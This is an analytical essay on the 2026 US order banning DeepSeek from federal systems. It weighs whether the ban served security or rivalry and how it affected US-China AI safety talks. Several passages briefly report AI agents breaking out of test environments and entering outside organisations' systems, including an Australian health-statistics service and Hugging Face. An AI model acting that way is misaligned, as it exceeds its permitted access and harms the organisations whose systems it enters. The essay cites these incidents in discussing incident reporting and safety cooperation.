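Snowflake and Vercel, the editorial's two examples, do use DeepSeek's technology, mainly as distributors. Snowflake added R1 to its AI service in early 2025, ran the model on its own systems and told customers that their data would not reach DeepSeek. Vercel offers software developers a single connection to many companies' models, including DeepSeek's. The developer chooses which host runs the model, and that choice determines where prompts go.

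Microsoft is a better example than either of why the method matters. It offers R1 to customers through its Azure cloud, as Tao mentions. But its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, because of the risk that data would go to China and that propaganda would shape the answers. He said the company had altered the model before offering it. Microsoft thus distinguished between the app and the weights, as Mullin's commands did not, even though it had strong commercial reasons to welcome a cheap model.

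These examples show that American businesses want access to DeepSeek, but they give little idea of how many rely on it. The House chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Their finding covers all Chinese developers, and several of the best-known cases involve companies other than DeepSeek. Tao's own examples include Amazon offering a Z.ai model and Meta reportedly using Alibaba's Qwen while training its own system. A company that lists DeepSeek among dozens of models in a catalogue could drop it in an afternoon, while one that has adapted its product to the model might need months to replace it.

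## Was the ban about security or about keeping the US lead?

The charge of preserving hegemony is about Mullin's motive for banning DeepSeek. He could be right about DeepSeek's weaknesses and still have banned it for another reason. Readers can test the charge by comparing what American officials would have done if they had mainly wanted to protect government data with what they would have done if they had mainly wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI. Only facts that are more likely under one motive than the other help to decide between them. Mullin's talk of security helps very little, since an official with either motive would have talked that way.

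| Question | If officials mainly wanted to protect government data | If officials mainly wanted to keep the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop using DeepSeek? | Agencies, and contractors working for them | As many American customers as possible |
| What happens to local copies? | Officials exempt them or make exceptions easy | Officials ban them too |
| Which other companies do officials exclude? | Any supplier a hostile state could use, strong or weak | Mainly strong competitors |
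| What else do officials do about DeepSeek? | Watch for data leaving government networks | Cut off its chips, customers and partners |
| What do governments with no lead to defend do? | Ban it as well | Leave it alone, unless Washington presses them |

### How far the order reaches

The order's limits fit a concern about data security better than an effort to keep the US lead. The order doesn't affect private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. The government has stronger tools. The Commerce Department can bar a foreign product from the whole American market on security grounds, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. It can also put a company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that stops American firms from supplying it without a licence.

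Officials had declined to blacklist DeepSeek as of June 2026, about five weeks before Mullin signed his order, according to Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog post that relies on unnamed sources. Blacklisting would have made it harder for the company to get American chips and software, which someone trying to slow it down would want. Officials may have held back only to protect trade talks with Beijing, but that would still mean they put the talks ahead of containment.

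Bot Mutiny also says that Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add controls against data leaks, and flag unusual activity until they had finished removing DeepSeek. These steps make sense for someone worried about data, and they do nothing to increase American AI companies' sales. But Mullin only encouraged these measures, which is a little odd if he thought the danger was pressing.

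The clause on third-party products is the order's best evidence that the ban was about rivalry, because it covers copies of DeepSeek that send nothing to China. But the government had treated Russia's Kaspersky the same way. DHS's 2017 directive against the company left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress then passed a broader ban, and officials wrote it into federal contracts, including those for very small purchases and ordinary off-the-shelf goods, as PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* explains. That contract rule covered products with Kaspersky components. So officials already knew that banning only a company's own products misses its code in other companies' products. This experience explains why Mullin included third-party products, but not why he made no exception for weights running on an American server. He may have wanted to hurt a competitor, but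 he may also have acted in haste or preferred a simple rule.

Congress went much further against Huawei. Under section 889 of a 2018 defence law, agencies generally cannot sign contracts with a company that relies on Huawei equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Under the DeepSeek order, a software company can keep DeepSeek in the product it sells to banks and offer agencies a version without it. Some companies may drop DeepSeek anyway, as Hu expected. But section 889 was a harsher precedent for anyone who wanted to use federal contracts to push DeepSeek out of American business, although the supply-chain law Mullin acted under may not have allowed him to copy it.

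Neither motive explains why the order names only DeepSeek, since Alibaba and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, also make strong models and run services from China. The order may single out DeepSeek because the Federal Acquisition Security Council can examine suppliers one at a time.

### Kaspersky, Huawei, Acronis and Anthropic

The supply-chain law grew out of the Kaspersky case, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. American officials feared that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help Russian intelligence, and Mullin makes nearly the same argument about DeepSeek and Chinese law. Officials first used the law in September 2025, against Acronis, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Neither Kaspersky nor Acronis threatened American leadership in technology, so officials do exclude foreign suppliers for other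 reasons.

Huawei is a more ambiguous precedent, because its strength in 5G gave Washington a competitive reason to oppose it. Britain, which had no comparable manufacturer to protect, also ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, but it did so after heavy American pressure. In May 2019 President Trump called Huawei "very dangerous" and, in the same remarks, suggested it could be part of a trade deal. His willingness to bargain over a security measure suggests that security was probably not his only reason for it.

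In 2026 the administration also labelled an American AI company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* describes a months-long dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on the Defense Department's use of its models, after which Trump told every federal agency to stop using them. If the administration had cared only about keeping American AI companies ahead, it probably would not have banned one of the best from federal use.

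But the case also weakens the security explanation. The dispute was about terms of use, so the administration had applied a label meant for compromised suppliers to a company that had refused its demands. One appeal judge called the designation a "spectacular overreach", though another asked whether courts should defer to the defence secretary, according to Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026). The case gives people some reason to want evidence when the same administration calls another supplier a risk.

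### American officials on staying ahead

The administration has said openly that it wants the US to lead in AI. In an executive order of January 2025, Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Digital Watch reports that Bessent said during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that the two countries could have good discussions about AI "because we are in the lead". He has also called keeping that lead critical.

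These statements make the rivalry explanation plausible, but they don't connect it to Mullin's order. A government that wants to win a race may also want to keep its staff's prompts out of a rival's hands. Officials' priorities are easier to see when the two aims conflict and they have to choose. In May, Trump put the lead before a security measure when he postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity because he did not want new rules to slow American companies or weaken their edge over China. In December 2025, however, he put money before the lead when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Officials did not have to make such a choice over the DeepSeek ban, because it served both aims and had few drawbacks for Washington.

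The clearest link between rivalry and the order comes from Congress. On the day DHS published the order, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, supported the ban in a committee statement, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). He called DeepSeek a tool for the party to spy, steal and get around export controls on the chips "that keep America ahead of the CCP", giving both spying and the American lead as reasons in the same sentence. Moolenaar did not write the order, but Mullin appears to have relied on his committee's 2025 report. Moolenaar evidently considers the ban too narrow, since he also wants Congress to bar all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems.

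### The choose-sides letter, Amodei's proposals and the chip rule

The State Department's draft letter is much stronger evidence that the US wanted to hold China back. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, had said that he did not want a "purity test" for its members and that a government that applied one "would quickly run out of friends", according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). By August his department had drafted a letter that amounted to such a test. The letter ruled out membership in rival initiatives, without naming China, and included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," which Qi and Yin quote from Reuters. An unnamed American official told Reuters more bluntly that "you can't have it both ways".

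The demand would have caused immediate trouble because Kazakhstan, a possible source of critical minerals, had joined both camps, as Martina reports in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post describes the American aim as starving China of resources in the AI race. That is the reporter's summary, not a line from the letter, but the draft is hard to read any other way, because protecting data in American offices does not require Kazakhstan to leave a Chinese organisation.

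The letter is limited as evidence about DeepSeek. Outlook Business' *China or US* reports that the draft was undated, that the State Department would not comment on it, and that officials were still preparing it in September. It also came from a different department with a different job. Zhao Minghao, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, describes Pax Silica as American hegemony reimagined, a way to make other countries depend on American technology. He writes that on 15 November Washington and its partners signed a further declaration on minerals, energy, chips and data centres. The letter, Pax Silica and the declaration do not concern what American agencies run on their own computers.

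Amodei was even more open about the aim. In September he proposed restrictions on chips, computing power and distillation that he believed would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, words the Global Times quoted. He is a competitor of DeepSeek and holds no public office, his company was in dispute with the government, and he published his proposals seven weeks after Mullin signed the order, so they are poor evidence of Mullin's motive. But they show how Americans who want a lead often defend it. Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, which makes an American lead a means to security. Someone who accepts that argument can think the ban was about both security and keeping the lead.

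The Commerce Department's chip-access rule is an example of a measure that could slow Chinese developers. Chinese companies had been using advanced chips they could not import by renting them in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026 suppliers have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access completely. Removing DeepSeek from a Treasury office has no comparable effect on a Chinese laboratory. The rule supports the charge that Washington wants to hold China back, though officials also defend chip controls as a way to limit Chinese military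 AI. It is only indirect evidence for the same charge against the DeepSeek order.

### Bans by states and other governments

Many governments with no AI lead to protect had restricted DeepSeek long before Mullin did. Texas, New York and Virginia acted in early 2025, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). Virginia's ban covered state devices, state equipment held by contractors, and state networks. Governor Glenn Youngkin said he wanted to keep the state's operations and information from the Chinese Communist Party (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks*, 2025). But American governors are part of the same national politics as the president, so their bans are not fully independent evidence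 of a security motive.

Foreign governments' restrictions on DeepSeek are some evidence that the security concerns were real. Taiwan told its public agencies to stop using DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, and Australia removed it from federal government devices a few days later, citing an unacceptable security risk. South Korean ministries followed. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on office machines, which suggests it was worried about confidential documents and not only about China.

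The Czech ban is the closest comparison to Mullin's order. In July 2025 the Czech government barred DeepSeek's products from public administration after a warning from its cybersecurity agency. The agency exempted open models from the warning if users could review the code and ran them locally, without contacting DeepSeek's servers. Mullin could have separated the service from the weights in the same way, since the Czech government was worried about the same Chinese laws.

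Several of these governments depend on American protection, and some may have taken their view of DeepSeek partly from Washington. But the known pressure came in April 2026, when the State Department told its diplomats to warn other countries about distillation by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). That was more than a year after the first foreign bans, so the warning cannot have caused them, though earlier private advice is still possible.

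### Why mixed motives fit best

The Republican chairmen of two House committees cited both security and the US lead in their report of 20 November 2026. They called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up the United States' own open models. American open models would give cautious agencies an alternative and help American developers win back customers. The administration has been trying to help them do so abroad, where a former official expected many countries to prefer Chinese open models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

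"Mixed motives" can be an evasion, because almost any evidence fits it. The explanation is useful only if it links specific parts of the policy to each motive. Worry about data explains why the order covers only government systems, as well as the advice to monitor networks and the similar bans abroad. Rivalry explains the draft letter and much of the policy on chips. It may also explain why legislators pursued DeepSeek so urgently, since an obscure Chinese chatbot with the same privacy policy would have attracted less attention. Either motive could explain the treatment of local copies.

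Different people may also have supported the ban for different reasons. A security official may have worried about prompts stored in China, and a legislator about losing the AI race. The rivalry is also part of what makes the data risky. American officials worry less about prompts stored in Ireland because they do not expect Irish intelligence to use them against the United States.

The published evidence about DeepSeek's data storage and security does not depend on Mullin's honesty. Even a memo proving that he wanted to protect the American lead would not show that DeepSeek is safe. A restaurant inspector who hopes to help his brother's café can still correctly report a blocked fire exit at a competitor.

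Motive matters more when the public has to take an official's word. If the case against DeepSeek rests partly on secret intelligence, people who think officials wanted to ban it anyway have good reason to be less trusting of how those officials summarize the intelligence. Motive also affects what officials are likely to do next. An official worried about data might accept a well-designed exemption for local copies, but one worried about competition would probably look for a reason to refuse it.

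### China's restrictions on foreign AI

Beijing restricts foreign technology on security grounds too, and in some respects more broadly. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values". If its service could influence public opinion, it must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. Apple therefore turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones in China, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025. Chinese network filters block ChatGPT, although OpenAI also chooses not to offer it in China.

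The rules for Chinese government offices resemble the DHS order more closely. Procurement guidelines from December 2023 steer agencies towards "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that all 18 processors on the first approved list were Chinese, so agencies would gradually replace Intel and AMD chips and Microsoft's Windows. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In May 2023 the Chinese internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory maker, citing "relatively serious" security problems. The regulator published no technical evidence, the same omission the Global Times complained of in the DeepSeek case.

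The Chinese government cites national security, the public interest and the need for "secure and controllable" technology to justify these measures. It has real grounds for concern. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the United States used technology companies' data and equipment for spying. Washington has also cut Chinese companies off from American chips and software, so a Chinese ministry that relies on them could lose its supply. American agencies that download DeepSeek's weights don't face this risk, because the company cannot take the copies back. On security of supply, China has a better case for replacing foreign hardware than Mullin had for banning local copies. The demand for socialist values, by contrast, protects the party's control over what people read.

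The charge of a double standard therefore holds against the Global Times as well as against Washington. If excluding a foreign supplier because of what it might do proves that security is a pretext, then Beijing's rules are a pretext too. A Chinese official could reply that China is not the dominant power and so has no hegemony to preserve. That distinction is fair, but the ban still doesn't prove the motive. Beijing has also begun to guard its own advantages. Days before DHS published the order, Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

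### Documents that could settle the question

The most useful documents are the Federal Acquisition Security Council's recommendation and the "affiliated evidence" that Mullin reviewed with it. They would show who first referred DeepSeek to the council, when, and whether the evidence concerned data, software or market share. Earlier drafts of the order could show whether anyone proposed an exemption for local copies and, if so, why it was dropped. Emails between DHS, the White House and American AI companies would help show whether competitors lobbied for the ban.

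CISA's decisions on exceptions might be just as informative. Suppose an agency asked to run DeepSeek on a machine with no internet connection, for a task with no sensitive data. If CISA approved, that would support the data explanation, but if it refused without giving a technical reason, that would support the rivalry explanation.

DeepSeek may already have part of the answer, because the supply-chain law requires the council to notify a company of a recommendation against it, share as much of the supporting information as national security allows, and give the company 30 days to respond. DeepSeek could publish any such notice. The law also lets a company challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of learning about it. The government would then have to give the judges its record, though it could keep classified parts from DeepSeek and the public. The deadline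 for a challenge is 18 December 2026 if DeepSeek first learned of the order on 19 October, but it has already passed if DHS notified the company in July.

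## Did the ban make joint work on AI risks harder?

Whatever Mullin's motive was, his order could have damaged the talks on AI that the two governments were setting up. The Global Times argued in its editorial that Washington erodes trust when it talks about cooperation while imposing bans. By early December 2026, no public evidence had emerged that the order cancelled or delayed a meeting. It is harder to tell whether the order made officials more guarded in meetings, since that would leave few public traces.

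### What the leaders had agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Their governments had held one such meeting before, in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold another while Joe Biden was president. The former American officials in Chow's article argued that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and weak points, which would be a reason to talk even if Washington distrusts Beijing.

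The new talks began in September, during trade negotiations in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the negotiations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic praise. Trump then hosted Xi in Washington on 24 and 25 September, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

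The White House and the Chinese State Council gave nearly identical accounts of the AI agreement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments set up a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

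Neither passage mentions access to the other country's market or promises to avoid new restrictions, so the DeepSeek order broke no published commitment on AI. When the commerce ministry accused Washington of disregarding the leaders' "common understandings", it was probably referring to the general agreement to build a stable relationship, which Xi says rests on respect, fairness and reciprocity. That agreement is worded too loosely for others to check whether a ban violates its spirit, though a government could sincerely believe that it does.

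The agreement was limited in other ways. Hours before the White House released its text, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither government has published a list of who takes part in the dialogue. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that by several accounts the incident channel is for now just an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing body of technical staff. Bessent and He also handle tariffs and trade restrictions. If that arrangement lasts, the same two officials will deal with both disputes over companies such as DeepSeek and warnings about dangerous models.

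Public statements also do not define an incident or specify what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Bessent could not tell from anything published so far whether he had to call He. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who worried that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

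The two sides also seem to want somewhat different things from the dialogue. Bessent expected it to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The best guide to the Chinese agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天). People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September, so the governments had left specific problems for November.

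Yuyuan Tantian expected the dialogue to cover three topics. The governments would first agree on categories and grades of AI risk, so that both meant the same thing by "major risk". They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and the consequences of failing to report. The third topic was a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say. Trump is unlikely to welcome such a framework. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in November he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. This disagreement would have made the dialogue difficult even if Mullin had never signed the order.

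### The order on the diplomatic calendar

Mullin signed the DeepSeek order two months before the Washington summit, and DHS made it public 24 days after the summit ended.

| Date (2026) | Talks | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing summit agrees on new AI safety talks | – |
| 24 July | – | Mullin signs the DeepSeek order |
| About 20 September | First exchange on AI, during trade talks in New York | – |
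| 24–25 September | Washington summit sets up the AI dialogue and incident channel | – |
| 19 October | – | DHS makes the DeepSeek order public |
| 13 November | First meeting of the new Board of Trade, by video | – |
| 16 November | – | Commerce Department announces tighter limits on access to AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The chip-access rule takes effect |
| Mid-December | Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | – |

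The dates support a stronger argument than the one the Global Times made. Washington negotiated an AI dialogue with Xi's government and hosted Xi while holding a signed, unpublished ban on China's best-known AI company. A Chinese official who learned this in October could reasonably wonder what else the Americans had not disclosed. The delay was probably routine, since DHS withheld its Acronis order for about as long. But DHS had not yet published that order on 20 October, so the official had little reason to believe this at the time.

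Beijing may also have known about the ban earlier, if the Federal Acquisition Security Council notified DeepSeek, as the law requires, and the company told the Chinese government. In that case, China agreed to the AI dialogue knowing about the ban, and the ban alone evidently did not deter it.

### Meetings after the announcement

The main meetings between the two governments went ahead after DHS published the order. Three weeks later, on 10 November, Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, and that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The Board of Trade, created at the May summit, first met on 13 November. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen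 even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The report does not mention DeepSeek, but it includes Xi's warning on Taiwan, so the Chinese side was willing to publish a disagreement it thought important enough. Xi may still have raised DeepSeek in private.

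Bessent was more specific the next day, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, this goes well beyond the understanding of November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reports only Xi's general sentence about human control and mentions no military agreement. Neither account explains how one country would check that the other was complying, and "involved" could mean anything from making a careful decision to pressing a button with little thought.

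The AI dialogue was due in November, but by the 17th neither government had announced a date. A week later Gilad Abiri, a commentator writing for 财新网 (the Chinese news site Caixin), still described it as set for that month. Press coverage up to early December does not seem to show whether it took place, was postponed or was cancelled. The governments may count their talks in Shenzhen as the promised dialogue, or officials may have met quietly. A missed deadline would be a small setback for joint work, and the DeepSeek order would be one of several possible causes.

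Ng began her account of the friction in Shenzhen with American limits on AI chips and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) summarised analysts' worries as the chip limits, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington, where Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections. That list does not include the DeepSeek ban. Of the American restrictions that autumn, the chip rule was much more likely than the ban to harm Chinese developers. The Commerce Department announced it three days before Xi was due to meet Trump, and Xi still attended.

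That weakens the claim that restrictions make cooperation impossible, but they may still make it harder. Xi was hosting the Shenzhen summit and wanted it to succeed, and both leaders had an interest in protecting the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. They might have met despite almost any provocation and still agreed on less about AI than they would have without the restrictions.

### The threatened countermeasures

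The commerce ministry had threatened "all necessary measures" if American actions caused substantive harm. Reports that followed in October mention the threat but no retaliation. Later retaliation could be hard to recognise, because a Chinese regulator can delay a licence or a merger without mentioning DeepSeek.

Two Chinese actions were probably not retaliation for the ban. Beijing's proposal to restrict exports of some advanced AI models came days before DHS published the order, so it can hardly have been a reply to the announcement. Chinese companies have also placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, and Beijing had been pushing companies towards domestic chips since well before October.

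China does sometimes carry out such threats. In the autumn of 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, which affected thousands of companies. Within two weeks Beijing announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The DeepSeek order affected one company, which lost any customers it had in federal offices, so the ministry could easily decide that the harm was not substantive.

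### Changes in tone

The order most clearly affected what Chinese officials and newspapers said, and that effect seems to have been brief. The Global Times had already softened its tone by 5 November, when it published the article by Tao. In mid-November Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokesperson who had criticised the ban, called for international cooperation on AI governance and rejected political divisions, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). The milder tone may have had more to do with the approaching summit than with any change of mind about DeepSeek.

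The people Tao quoted from the Wuzhen conference were more interested in business than in government talks. Debora Comparin, the digital trust specialist who called there for constructive cooperation, thought Chinese and American companies could join European ones in writing technical rules that would let AI agents from different makers work together securely. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing warned that controls on chips and scrutiny of investment could raise costs and split supply chains. Tao does not report him saying that these measures had damaged work on safety.

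Some of the commercial cooperation that Tao described is relevant to safety. In October an American industry foundation for AI agents announced new shared projects, including Alibaba's OpenSandbox. The software runs agents in an isolated environment, which limits the damage when an agent misbehaves. Engineers at competing companies in both countries can use and improve the code without waiting for Bessent and He. However, Tao chose his examples to show that cooperation was continuing, and Alibaba had presumably prepared the project long before anyone outside government knew of the DeepSeek order.

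American officials did not soften their language. In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He insisted that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He was trying to keep safety separate from rivalry, which the Global Times doubts is possible.

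### Whether cooperation needs trust first

China's own conduct is the best evidence for the Global Times's argument, although the newspaper did not cite it. Beijing has repeatedly broken off safety talks with Washington over other disputes. It suspended talks on climate and between military commanders in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It declined a call from the American defence secretary after the balloon incident of February 2023. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI incident channel could similarly fail during a crisis, when both countries would need it.

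However, all three cases involved Taiwan or the armed forces, whereas a ban on software in federal offices is a technology restriction. China has usually responded to such restrictions by protesting, and sometimes by retaliating in trade, while continuing to meet US officials. Xi met Biden in Bali in November 2022, five weeks after the United States imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chips. The Geneva talks of 2024 took place on the day Biden announced large tariff increases on Chinese electric cars and chips. The Chinese delegation complained there about US restrictions on China's AI industry but stayed for the meeting.

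A ban can also leave less time to agree on what counts as a major risk, if Chinese delegates spend the first hour of every session protesting about DeepSeek. The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement, and the complaint about restrictions may have been part of the reason, though the two delegations also came with different priorities.

The Global Times treats trust as something Washington must supply before cooperation can work, but Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the two countries can begin without it. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) rejects a comprehensive treaty because the governments do not yet agree on which risks are the most serious. He also rejects the view that talking is pointless until China is desperate. He proposes a series of small agreements on preventing extreme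 risks, handling crises and developing tools for checking that the other side keeps its word. He expects each agreement to build some of the trust that the next requires.

Under Singer's method, specialists would compare their general approaches to testing models but withhold the techniques they use to provoke dangerous behaviour, since a rival could misuse those. They could discuss how to test more models for more kinds of threat, or how to stop an AI agent escaping from its test environment. American experts could explain how they decided who should have access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, without revealing how it works. They could also discuss a public investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and entered other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Both countries have an interest in such lessons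 because the next model to escape could come from either country and reach the other.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested a similar start, with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. But he warned that distrust between the governments could get in the way. Singer published his essay six weeks before DHS revealed the order. The order probably doesn't undermine his plan, since he assumes that both countries will keep competing hard, but it may make one part more awkward. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would be a natural American participant in exchanges about model testing, but it also published the tests that Lutnick used to celebrate American dominance over DeepSeek. A Chinese specialist might reasonably hesitate to discuss weaknesses with CAISI's staff, because Lutnick could make them public.

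Y. Tony Yang, a health-policy scholar, argues that governments are judging the AI dialogue by the wrong comparison. Most people compare the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline suits nuclear weapons, Yang writes, because a handful of states own them, keep them in known places and control them through chains of command. AI models spread much more widely. On the platform OpenRouter, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, and they handled about two thirds of the tokens in poorer countries. If a fault appears in a model that thousands of companies have downloaded, a call between two senior officials will not reach the people running it. Yang would treat AI risk like a pathogen and set up an early-warning system for it.

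The World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks show how such a system can set a threshold for reporting. A country's health officials must notify the organisation within 24 hours if they judge that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The US–China incident channel has no such published test, and a similar list for AI would address much of LaRoche's concern.

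Outbreak reporting also suggests that a ban could most plausibly damage joint safety work by discouraging laboratories from disclosing dangers. After South Africa reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries soon stopped flights from southern Africa. A government that expects this treatment has a reason to report late. A Chinese laboratory that finds a dangerous fault in its own model may likewise fear that American officials will cite its warning in the next exclusion order, as Mullin cited DeepSeek's own privacy policy in this one. Caution could keep the laboratory quiet even if it was not angry about the ban.

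It is not known whether any laboratory has reacted this way, and an outsider could hardly observe it. The two governments could reduce the danger by agreeing not to use incident reports as grounds for trade restrictions, much as aviation regulators often protect pilots who report their own mistakes. The US government would find that hard to promise, because a report might reveal a flaw that American agencies need to act on at once.

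Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk, two specialists on China, are more suspicious of Beijing and see its diplomacy on AI governance as itself a bid for influence. China's conduct in 2026 gives this view some support. In July Xi paired his complaint about national security with offers to developing countries, and Chinese state media later called for the dialogue with Washington to include more countries' voices. Winning those countries' support would give China customers for its models and votes on technical standards.

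On this view, the complaint that the DeepSeek ban harms cooperation is part of the campaign because it presents China as the responsible power and the United States as the obstacle, so American negotiators should be careful about easing restrictions in return for a friendlier atmosphere. But a country can seek influence through proposals that are also useful. The United States gained influence by promoting nuclear safeguards after 1945, and the safeguards still made it harder to build a bomb in secret. Negotiators can judge a Chinese proposal for an incident threshold by whether the threshold would have covered the OpenAI case, whatever China's reasons for offering it.

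### The experience of unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials from both countries have been discussing AI risks for years in track-two dialogues, meetings of people who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began one on AI and national security in 2019, the year the US government put Huawei on its trade blacklist. The group has since published a joint glossary, which matters because the governments still lack an agreed meaning for "major risk".

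A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought Chinese and Western computer scientists to Beijing in March 2024, well after the first chip controls. They agreed on several "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The controls had not stopped these experts from meeting or reaching conclusions.

The record of these expert meetings is weaker evidence about governments. The people who attend already believe in talking, and have no secrets to trade and no authority over a laboratory. Experts had discussed human control of nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in 2024, but officials had their own reasons to want it, so the experts may deserve only a little of the credit.

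Yuyuan Tantian spoke to participants in the unofficial talks before its October article and was more hopeful afterwards than it had been some months earlier. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could act first while the federal government was slow, building trust and rules that others could copy later. Many of the leading American laboratories are in California, so its rules could matter, although a state cannot make a treaty with China. These conversations took place before DHS revealed the DeepSeek order, and interviewing the same people again would be a better test of the order's effect than the ministries' public statements.

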